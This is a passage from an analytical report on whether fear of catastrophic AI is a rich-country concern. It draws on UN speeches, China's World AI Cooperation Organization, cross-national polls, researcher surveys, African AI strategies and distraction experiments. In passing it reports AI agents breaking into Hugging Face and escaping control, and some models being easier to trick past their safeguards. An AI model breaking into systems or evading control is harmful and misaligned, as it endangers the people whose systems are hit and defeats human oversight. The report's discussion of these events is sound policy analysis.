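Nigeria came closest to attacking caution itself when it refused to surrender to "paranoia". Vice-President Kashim Shettima accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but weighed this against its power "to transform healthcare, education, agriculture, governance and economic productivity". He named no rule or treaty that Nigeria would reject in the passage that Jahangir and Hendrix quote, so it is hard to say what the refusal means in practice.

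DR Congo and Bangladesh complained more about exclusion than about AI's dangers. At the Security Council, DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users", according to Dunya News. She also objected to their being given standards they had little part in writing. A government can hold this view and still want strict rules, provided it helps to write them. India's position suits a country with engineers and money, but a right to develop national models is worth much less to a state without the chips to train one.

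South Africa and DR Congo both tied AI to their minerals. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted more "beneficiation", or processing ore at home so that more of the profit stays there. DR Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and in 2025 it moved the world price by suspending exports and then setting quotas. But it has less power over AI than over cobalt, because most cobalt goes into batteries and metal alloys, and chips need very little of it.

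Higher demand for minerals may not help the people who live near the mines either. The American research group Rethink Priorities expects it to worsen the "resource curse" in fragile states, where a small elite lives off the exports and has little need to govern well. The group thinks AI could entrench such elites and will not reform them by itself.

Argentina's position was different. President Javier Milei objected that regulation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create", an argument that would apply equally to a rich country such as Switzerland. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and DR Congo for an international fund, and a consistent supporter of free markets would probably dislike both. Limited liability for companies that use AI agents would also make victims bear more of the cost of an accident. Milei's nearest ally on this subject was Donald Trump,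 who was then dismissing concerns about AI risk as a "hoax".

The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, had already put the majority position more fully. It told the first UN Global Dialogue, a meeting open to all member states in Geneva in July, that for the Global South AI is "first and foremost a development issue". Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) makes seven requests. It asks for developing countries to control the national data that companies use for training, and to share in the proceeds. It also calls for infrastructure money through a proposed Global Fund on AI, compulsory technology transfer with technical help, and expanded partnerships between developing countries. The remaining requests are for open-source AI, national rules that work together without being identical, and a real part in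 setting standards, safety approaches and evaluations.

Safety is part of these requests. The South Centre wants countries to be able to test and verify AI systems themselves, and says that access without the capability to use it "does not amount to inclusion", which fits Penda's experience with coaching. The requests are weaker on how to achieve these aims. No institution can compel an American company to transfer its technology, and the statement doesn't specify the size of the fund. Different national rules make sense for medical or farming software, but for frontier models they raise the same problem as lighter safety duties for poor countries.

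### China's offer

China has built a diplomatic programme around this view. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building. China and Zambia also chair a group of about eighty countries and UN bodies that holds seminars on the subject (Basu, *China's Pivot on Global AI*, 2026). In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement to create it on 16 July 2026, on the eve of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese foreign ministry had described the organization's aim as bridging the AI divide and spreading the technology's benefits (China Daily, *Agreement on global AI organization signed*, 2026).

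The organisation has a decision-making council and a secretariat. Its priorities are capacity-building, matching countries that need technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members, including eight that joined soon after the ceremony. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify it and that there were 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

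India, Nigeria, Bangladesh and DR Congo focused on access or national control in their speeches in New York, but they are not on SESEC's list, which includes Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Sharing China's view of the problem therefore does not seem to be enough to make a government join. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa are on the list and also signed the Finland–Norway call for control of frontier models when it was launched, so at least three governments see no contradiction between wanting more AI and wanting tighter control of the most advanced systems.

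Xi Jinping set out the offer at the conference, in a keynote speech published as *Full text* (2026). Over five years China will give developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. It will set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It will also let 30 countries use its AI system for weather warnings. The audience included officials from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

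The training is modest, since each of the 134 members of the G77 would get only seven or eight places a year if China divided them equally. BlueDot Impact's online courses in AI safety had already reached almost as many people. The weather system could matter more, because early flood warnings save lives even in countries with no AI industry, but it needs local records and officials who can act on the alerts. Nobody outside the new organisation seems to know how it will pay for its work. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks that so far it mostly brings together things China was already doing country by country.

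Several of these experts agree that China stands to gain. Blablová expects it to win a dependable group of supporters for its positions at the UN and openings for its AI companies. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments from Stanford, Kendra Schaefer describes free Chinese models as a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She thinks China is betting that a Shanghai-based body will attract countries that can't afford American models and are tired of following other people's rules. Basu stresses political control, since a model made in China might censor material on the right to protest wherever people use it.

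These are forecasts about an organisation that is a few months old. Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed the institutions China proposed, but within two months 28 other countries had signed up. Some of them had long been close to China, however, and signing an agreement does not commit them to Chinese views on censorship. The strategy may also be expensive. Alicia García Herrero, writing for CEIAS, points out that a company cannot charge much for a model that anyone can download, so Chinese developers may struggle to earn enough to keep up.

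China's motives don't settle whether a health ministry in Zambia should accept the help, because a free model that works well is useful whoever benefits from its spread. The ministry would need to know that, as Blablová notes, some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones. It would also need a plan for losing access to newer versions, because media reports suggest that China may restrict its open models.

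Frontier risk did come up in Shanghai. Xi said that AI must always stay under human control, and in the Chinese text he referred to loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, believes this was his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI, though she doubts he meant quite what Western safety researchers mean by it. The offer to developing countries included training and weather warnings but nothing on testing frontier models.

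### Whether safety can wait for growth

In one version of the view, countries can deal with safety once they are rich. This is partly right, because richer countries respond better when technology goes wrong, so growth eventually makes a country safer. But growth is slow. An extra 4% over ten years would not enable Malawi to handle a serious cyberattack, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face already exist.

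Some of the risks have also arrived before the benefits. Police in Uganda use facial recognition, and data workers in Nairobi have spent years in court. A government that postpones all rules until it is richer leaves such people unprotected in the meantime.

Jobs are a harder case, because poor countries can lose them to AI even if they don't adopt it. Like Abungu and colleagues, Rethink Priorities worries that automation will erode the advantage of cheap labour. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, assumes AI powerful enough to speed up growth in rich countries and asks what other countries should do. He argues that unless these countries act, hundreds of millions of people will fall further behind, go hungry and die earlier than they need to. He recommends that poor countries help their firms acquire as many AI-driven machines as they can.

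Proenca starts from much the same expectation about AI as people who fear catastrophe. He published the first part of his argument with Coefficient Giving, which funds much of their work. If he is right, rejecting AI would not protect Bangladesh's garment workers, and the fear of being left behind is itself a fear of advanced AI. He calls the problem close to hopeless at first sight because exporting gets harder and capital tends to flow to rich countries.

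Dependence on foreign AI gets harder to reverse over time, so delay is riskier than it is with most other problems. For example, a health ministry might adopt a foreign AI assistant because the first two years are cheap. Nurses would learn to use it, the ministry would store records in the supplier's format, and local software firms would build their products on top of it. A local company that might have made a rival would find no customers and close. If the supplier doubled the price in the third year, the ministry would pay it. *Artificial Intelligence as Economic Infrastructure*, an article in the *Cornell Policy Review*, describes a similar trap, in which governments accept suppliers' terms because they are short of money and need to deliver services, and the recurring cost of running foreign models leaves them less to spend on building local ability.

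The ministry has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, when the useful precautions are also cheap. It can insist on a right to move its data elsewhere, on notice before the supplier withdraws a model, and on a few weeks of tests in the languages its patients speak. These protections should not wait, but it is reasonable to put off building a national institute that can analyse frontier models in depth. Such an institute is expensive, and several countries could share one. Many poor countries already do something similar with medicines, relying on the World Health Organization to check quality so that each of them need not build a full laboratory.

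### Who pays and who sells

The view is most open to criticism over what governments can afford. Public debt is already high in much of the developing world. In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, a commentary for the Center for Global Development, Grigorian (2026) warns that governments have little room for costly AI industrial policies. He adds that they often measure the full budget cost badly. Tax breaks, for example, lose revenue that does not show up as spending. India has promised foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047, and Uzbekistan offers data centres tax exemptions and cheap electricity. If neighbouring countries compete to offer more, most of the gain goes to the companies.

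Analysts at the credit-rating agency Moody's expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.5% a year across 106 countries, Fortune (2026) reported. But they say a government with weak finances has to either borrow now and take the risk or wait longer for the gains. Borrowing may be getting harder too. In *AI, austerity and private profits* (2026), Eurodad, a European network of debt campaigners, criticises the IMF and World Bank for promoting investment in AI as a path to growth after warning in October that the AI boom was helping to drain capital from the Global South.

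Critics also charge that technology companies encourage the optimism because they profit from it. The companies do encourage it. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has been telling governments since February 2024 that every country must own the production of its own intelligence, Tech Policy Press reports. Nvidia sells most of the chips for doing so. The same article cites a count of 103 separate capabilities that make up a country's AI, more than any government could fund. The Tony Blair Institute, which advises many governments, has argued that complete self-sufficiency is out of reach. That is very likely true, but the institute has a financial interest too, because it gets much of its money from the foundation of Larry Ellison, a founder of Oracle, which rents out computing power.

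This is evidence of salesmanship, but weak evidence that ministers believe in AI because of it. DR Congo's government can see without Nvidia's help that most Congolese lack electricity and that other countries profit from Congolese minerals. The charge of salesmanship is a stronger objection to particular purchases than to the general view. A minister who wants better clinics has a good reason to be interested in AI, but still has to ask whether a national data centre is the way to get them.

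Grigorian thinks the affordable route is to adopt existing AI, by governing better and making it easier for businesses to use it. Some of the obstacles have little to do with AI. The Center for Global Development cites 2023 figures showing that 63% of Africans owned a mobile phone but only 37% used the internet. A chatbot that worked by text message could reach many phone owners who don't use the internet, but phone companies mark up text messages so steeply that one can cost as much as 58,775 messages of similar size sent over mobile data. Getting a telecoms regulator to lower that price would probably improve access more than building a small national data centre, and for far less public money.

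## Whether people and governments in poorer countries worry less about AI

Ministers in poorer countries who ask for more AI may not share the views of their citizens or of the scientists who work there. The claim that fear of advanced AI is a rich-country concern is therefore about all three groups, and evidence about one group is weak evidence about the others.

The word "worry" is ambiguous too. A nurse in Copenhagen and a nurse in Nairobi might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe in their lifetimes at 5%. The Dane counts it among her biggest worries, but the Kenyan does not, because her hospital has not paid her for two months. They agree about the danger and differ only in what else they have to worry about. A colleague would also leave it off her list if she had barely heard of AI. Most opinion polls cannot distinguish these three cases.

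### Public opinion

*How People Around the World View AI* (2025), by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, is one of the better comparisons between countries. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and several thousand more in the United States. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. IT-Online reported that the medians across the 25 countries were 34% more concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited.

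A country's wealth is a poor guide to how worried its people are about AI. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Greece and Brazil were mainly concerned, though Brazil is much poorer than the other four. The lowest shares were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Pew interviewed roughly 1,200 people per country, so the small gap between South Korea and India could be due to chance, but the gap between Brazil and either country could not.

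Other polls find more enthusiasm in poorer countries. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of 47 countries in which 57% of people in emerging economies said they trusted AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Stanford HAI drew on that survey and several others, and found that South-East Asians were consistently the most optimistic, while North Americans and Europeans were more sceptical. But South-East Asia includes wealthy Singapore as well as poorer Indonesia, so region may explain as much of the difference as income does.

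The poll with the widest coverage suggests that people in poorer countries worry more about AI. Interviewers for the 2021 World Risk Poll asked 125,000 people in 121 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 39% expected it mostly to help and 28% mostly to harm. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* describes optimism in technology hubs and distrust in low-income regions.

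The 2019 wave of the same poll fits neither story well. Researchers at Oxford found that 49% of people in Latin America and the Caribbean and 47% in North America expected mostly harm from AI, against 25% in South-East Asia and 11% in East Asia. On that evidence, Latin Americans were about as pessimistic as the much richer North Americans, and the sharpest divide was between the Americas and Asia.

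Both waves of the World Risk Poll came before ChatGPT, so their figures are dated. In the United States, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI*. The World Risk Poll still matters here because the newer surveys leave out the poorest countries. None of the 25 countries Pew surveyed is low-income by the World Bank's definition. Recent polls that compare rich and poor countries mostly compare rich countries with middle-income ones such as Brazil, India and Kenya.

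### What the polls miss

Survey results also depend on how pollsters find respondents. Pew interviewed people face to face in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and most of the other poorer countries it covered. The Ipsos AI Monitor, which surveyed about 23,000 people in 30 countries in 2025, relies largely on online panels. Ipsos warns that its respondents in countries such as Indonesia and South Africa are more urban, better educated and richer than the general population, and that their answers reflect the views of its more "connected" members.

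Online polls can be far off in countries where many people are offline. Suppose that 40% of a country's adults use the internet regularly and that 30% of them worry about AI, while 50% of the rest do. Then 42% of all adults worry about AI, but an online poll would report 30%. Weighting the sample by age and sex would not correct this unless the pollster also reached people offline.

Online polls probably overstate enthusiasm for AI in the Global South. Pew found that highly educated people around the world were more likely to be excited about AI, and online panels in poorer countries include too many of them. This bias doesn't explain India's low score in Pew's survey, because Pew interviewed people there in their homes.

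Lack of familiarity may partly explain lower worry in poorer countries. Around half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya, according to Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant*. Pew Research Center reported that 14% had heard nothing about it in the median country. Polls can show different levels of worry in two countries even if informed people feel the same in both. If half of the people who know about AI are worried and nobody else is, a poll will find 45% worried in a country where 90% know about it, and 20% in one where 40% do.

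If people in poorer countries worry less about AI because they have heard less about it, more news could close the gap. But within countries, the people who know most about AI tend to be more excited about it, so greater awareness in Kenya could instead make more people enthusiastic. Low awareness may also be only part of the explanation, since South Korea is among the most connected societies in the world and people there were no more worried than people in India.

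None of these survey questions mentions extinction or loss of control. Pew asked about AI in "daily life", which probably makes people think of jobs, schools and fake videos. A Brazilian and an American who both say they are concerned may be concerned about entirely different things. The World Risk Poll asks about the next 20 years, so its question could cover catastrophe, but someone who expects to lose a job at a call centre would also answer "mostly harm". Ipsos asks separately whether AI products make people nervous and whether they make people excited, so a person can agree with both statements. About half agreed with each in 2025.

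GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll that comes closer to measuring priorities. Public First, a British research firm, asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their main concerns for the next five years. Just over a third included AI development, placing it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers. Seven of the countries were emerging economies, including India, Nigeria and Vietnam. The overall figure doesn't show whether Nigerians and Germans ranked AI similarly, and "AI development" could worry people because it is moving too fast or because their country is missing out on it.

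The Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, asks people around the world more detailed questions about AI in its Global Dialogues. Each round has roughly 1,000 participants from more than 60 countries, an average of fewer than 20 per country. The answers help show how people in many places reason about AI, but the national samples are far too small to establish, for example, that Ghanaians worry less than Belgians.

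Together, the polls are good evidence that concern about AI in general is not confined to rich countries, but they are almost no help in judging whether fear of catastrophe is. All of them predate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which gave people everywhere a concrete example of AI agents escaping control.

### AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers do include questions about catastrophe, but they cover a narrow group. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a Californian research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more. So these fears are common well beyond the charities and institutes that first worked on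 them.

The sample is much less informative about geography. Most papers at those conferences come from the United States, China and Europe. A computer scientist in Kampala who adapts speech recognition to Luganda might never publish at one, and so never receive the questionnaire. An African researcher who does publish at them has quite possibly moved to California or London. The survey measures opinion in the places that lead AI research, including the opinions of immigrants who work there.

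An older survey by the same group did compare regions, but on a different question. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 30 years among those who took their first degree in Asia and 74 years among those who took it in North America. The gap was about the same between the two largest national groups, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years).

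This counts somewhat against the suspicion that very advanced AI is a Western fantasy, since researchers from Asia thought it much closer. But the regional comparison covered only timing, and someone who expects such machines soon may look forward to them. It also compared Asia with North America rather than poorer countries with richer ones. The survey is a decade old, too, so few respondents can still hold the forecasts they made before anyone had built a large language model.

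Researchers' views can't be taken as the public's. Stanford HAI found that AI experts and the public differ widely in their views of how AI will affect employment, the economy and healthcare. A survey of computer scientists in Nairobi would therefore be weak evidence of what most Kenyans think.

### What African governments emphasise

Abiy Ahmed, the prime minister of Ethiopia, said in 2026 that "our slumber" worried him more than AI. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), the most systematic study so far of how African governments talk about AI, opens with this quotation. It covers 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from ten states and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, as well as the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the Union's own.

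Much of the study depends on Iluobe and Selvan's own distinction between "proximate" and "structural" safety. Proximate safety covers near-term and fairly tractable risks from AI systems already in use, such as disinformation, surveillance, biased decisions and cybercrime. A government can deal with some of these through its own laws. Structural safety covers longer-term risks that grow as AI becomes more capable, including the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democratic accountability and human oversight, and systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. No country can manage these alone. Iluobe and Selvan say that neither kind of safety matters more, and that failures of proximate safety can contribute to structural risks, as when disinformation weakens the institutions that are supposed to check the powerful.

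The researchers read every document in full and rated it by hand, because they judged the collection too small and too varied for software to sort by topic. They rated each strategy on its overall tone, its emphasis on development, the prominence of safety, and how thoroughly it provided for implementation. They then sorted the speakers into "development champions", who present AI mainly as a source of growth, "governance advocates", who stress regulation and ethics, and "strategic balancers", who do a good deal of both.

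All 13 national strategies rated high for their emphasis on development. Nigeria ties AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be Africa's AI hub. The ratings for safety varied much more.

| Government | Safety in its strategy | Safety in its speeches | Type of speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
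| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development champion |
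| Zambia | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not covered | Not covered |
| Uganda | Not covered | Low | Development champion |

Nine countries have both ratings. In four of them (Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia), leaders gave safety less weight in speeches than officials gave it in the strategy. South Africa was the only one where leaders gave it more. One likely reason is the difference in audience. Officials, often with foreign advisers, write a strategy that is expected to include a chapter on risk, while a president at a technology conference is trying to attract investors. Nigeria's defiant statement at the UN in September fits this pattern, since its strategy contains a formal framework for assessing risk.

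Governments that did discuss safety concentrated on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to concentrated power, the erosion of democracy, dependence on foreign technology or the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems. They conclude that structural risks seemingly get "no attention at all", but their own evidence contradicts this. They write that Morocco has gone further than any other African country in stressing the risks of advanced AI.

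The finding also depends on how Iluobe and Selvan separate proximate risks from structural ones. Their evidence that African governments concentrate on proximate risks includes the fact that Kenya's strategy treats "data colonialism" and the power of large platforms as problems for government. By their own definition, both look at least partly structural. Dependence on foreign companies is also among African ministers' most common complaints at the UN. The study is more convincing on loss of control, which does seem to be missing from most of these documents, than on power and dependence.

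Iluobe and Selvan suggest that governments might neglect AI safety partly because resources are scarce, and partly because large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as priorities. The usual explanation is that safety is a luxury that can wait for economic growth. They quote the Nigerian banker Tony Elumelu, who has argued that Africa should not even discuss AI while it lacks ordinary power supplies, but reply that some of the harms are already happening. They also give a practical reason why governments might act on deepfakes before concentrated power. A deepfake has an obvious victim, who may well be a politician, and existing regulators know roughly how to respond, whereas concentrated power has no particular victim and no ministry responsible for it.

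Their ratings offer some further evidence against the luxury explanation. Rwanda and Ethiopia are poorer than Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire, but their strategies scored higher on safety. Thirteen countries are too few to establish a pattern, but if attention to safety simply rose with national wealth, the two richer countries would probably have scored higher.

The ratings need some caution. Iluobe and Selvan do not report the standard check for this kind of work, in which two people rate the same document separately and compare the results. Another reader might well have rated Ghana's strategy medium. The 35 speeches and statements average about three per government, so one unusual speech could change a country's rating. The sample includes only statements mainly about AI, and events devoted to AI are likely to attract enthusiastic speeches. It also leaves out some statements because of language.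 The paper has small inconsistencies too. The number of national strategies is 12 in the introduction but 13 in the method section, and the text groups Ethiopia with the countries that pay little attention to safety, which matches the country's speeches but not its strategy.

Iluobe and Selvan thank participants at an effective altruism conference in London for inspiring some of their thinking, so they have links to the community that did most to spread concern about advanced AI. Those links may explain why they treat the lack of attention to structural risk as a mistake rather than a reasonable choice, but are no reason to doubt the ratings. They would also readily agree that their 13 countries are not typical, since most African states have no AI strategy and these are the more engaged ones.

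The study includes no rich governments, which is its most serious limit for judging whether poorer ones worry less. Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* and America's *AI Action Plan*, both from 2025, are also largely about growth and competition, and would probably score high on the study's scale for emphasis on development. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that Africa is not unique in putting adoption before governance. Their study shows that African governments talk much more about opportunity than about catastrophe, but it doesn't show whether European governments are very different.

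### The written submissions to the UN

The UN collected AI priorities from governments, organisations and individuals across all regions before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. It reports receiving 1,532 submissions by the end of April. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most of the other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The ITU is the UN's telecommunications agency and helped organise the meeting.

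The split between states that want AI and everyone else, who fears it, is much less clean than it looks. The form asked respondents to tick up to four of seven themes, without ranking them. The theme that came "first" in a group was therefore presumably the one ticked by the most respondents, and it may not have been anyone's top priority.

Comparing rankings can be misleading. Suppose 100 governments reply, and all of them tick capacity-building while 95 tick safety. Of 500 campaign groups, 400 tick safety and 390 tick capacity-building. Safety ranks first only among the campaign groups, yet a larger share of governments chose it (95%, against 80%). The ITU published its ranking without percentages, so readers can't tell from it whether the real gap was large or trivial.

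The option respondents ticked, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", is broad. The Global South Alliance, one of the two coalitions behind the July statement on AI's unjust global order, chose it. In its submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Alliance explained that trustworthiness must include democratic oversight, public accountability and protection from harmful uses. It also urged the UN to move beyond a narrow idea of "AI safety" and complained about rules shaped by "hypothetical future risks". The UN counts this submission as a vote for safety, as it would one from someone who fears extinction.

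The governments' first choice was capacity-building. The Alliance did not include it among its four priorities, but elsewhere in the form it asked for money and a roadmap for capacity-building.

The UN's summaries rank the themes only by type of respondent, so they don't show how priorities differ by region. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group. It is therefore unlikely that only Europeans and North Americans put safety near the top. This isn't proof, because Asia includes wealthy countries such as Japan and South Korea, and because anyone could send a submission, and people who choose to write to the UN about AI are not typical of their countries.

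The published ranking for governments doesn't separate rich countries from poor ones, and developing countries would dominate any count of governments because they are a majority at the UN. Even if each of the 193 member states had sent one submission, governments would have accounted for only about one in eight submissions. The ranking supports the view that governments as a group strongly want capacity-building, but most poorer governments have already said this in their speeches. It does not show that poorer governments want safety less than rich ones do.

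### A survey that would settle it

A way to ask the public already exists. Since 2005, Gallup, an American polling company, has regularly surveyed random, nationally representative samples in more than 150 countries. In most years, these samples represent over 98% of the world's people aged 15 and older. Interviewers visit people in most countries and telephone them in the richest ones, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026). The foundation has added questions to Gallup's survey four times. Its question about AI, described in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *A Digital World* (2022), was too general to show whether anyone feared catastrophe, but the same interviewers could ask more specific ones.

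Researchers comparing concern about AI across countries would first need to ask how much each person had heard about AI. They could then describe loss of control in a sentence or two of plain language and ask how likely it was to cause a disaster that killed millions of people, making clear that "don't know" was an acceptable answer. The description can itself create fear, so half of the sample should get a version that also mentions how AI might help medicine or farming. People could then rank AI catastrophe against other worries such as hunger, crime and unemployment, and separately against other harms from AI, such as fraud and surveillance. About 1,000 interviews per country would be enough to detect a gap of around six percentage points between two countries. The sample would have to include the low-income countries that recent polls leave out.

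Surveys of experts should put the same questions to people in university departments, companies and ministries in every region, not only to those who publish at the leading conferences. To compare governments, at least two readers could rate strategies and speeches from rich and poor countries on the same scale, with country names removed where possible. The UN says it has put the submissions to the Dialogue on its website, so a researcher could sort them by region without running a new survey.

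Suppose Kenyans and Danes gave similar odds of an AI catastrophe, but Kenyans ranked it well below jobs and hospitals. Critics could correctly say it was not a Kenyan priority, but they would be wrong to call it a foreign fear. If Kenyans gave much lower odds even after hearing the description, it would be more accurate to call it a fear of richer countries, though a poll could not show whose estimate of the danger was right.

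## Whether attention to catastrophe displaces attention to present harms

Polls can show how worried people are about AI, but the critics' charge that fear of catastrophe hides present harms is a claim about cause and effect. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Attention, money and political time for dealing with AI are limited.
2. Talk of catastrophe takes a large share of them.
3. Without that talk, the same attention, money and time would have gone to present harms.
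4. Talk of catastrophe therefore leaves present harms with less.

Time and money are limited, and researchers can measure how much of each goes to catastrophic AI risks. Whether this displaces work on present harms depends mostly on how the time and money would otherwise have been used, which nobody can observe. Suppose a donor funds research on rogue AI agents. Data workers in Nairobi lose the full amount of her grant if she would otherwise have paid their lawyers, but they lose nothing if she would have bought bed nets against malaria.

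*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions the causal steps in a related version of this argument, in which talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment and so distracts from real harms. It offers a simpler explanation of the timing, which is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people afraid. Even if the fear did increase investment, it would not follow that anyone neglected current harms as a result.

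### The experiments on public opinion

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists in Zurich. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

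One group of participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate harms such as biased decisions, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Those in the second rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be if they happened, and those in the third rated all three.

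The table gives the average change among people who read the existential headlines. A result with an adjusted P value below 0.05 is usually treated as more than chance. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
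| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
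| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised it. In every group of the third experiment, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

The only result that favours the critics is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce that fall, and its published P value implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a true fall of 0.42 looks unlikely.

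The paper's title is slightly stronger than its evidence supports. Hoes herself was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

The experiments have larger limits as evidence about the whole world. All the participants lived in the United States or Britain, and nobody appears to have repeated the work in a poorer country. The result might differ in Kenya, where few people have heard much about AI and five alarming headlines could be a large part of what someone knows about it. The participants also read the headlines in a single sitting, which is a poor approximation of following the news for years.

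The third limit is that rating concerns separately doesn't force people to choose between them. Someone can give both extinction and biased hiring nine out of ten, but a finance minister can't spend the same money on both. The first two experiments did ask people to rank outcomes, and the second asked about support for AI policies, but the published test of distraction uses the separate ratings. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in taking the study as proof that the charge of distraction "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, better interprets the study as evidence against distraction in individual minds that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' agendas.

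Warnings of extinction may also do little to move the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that communication centred on existential risk has not led to sustained public action. They say concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction takes little public attention away from present harms, but it also attracts few new supporters who might help address those harms.

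### What the news covers

The widest count of news coverage comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which found 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described at least one negative effect of AI. The articles date from January 2022 to October 2024, and each could count under several headings.

| Type of risk | Share of articles |
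|---|---|
| Societal (mostly jobs, the economy and political deception) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (mostly privacy and discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health, loss of creativity) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (child abuse material, hate speech and similar) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

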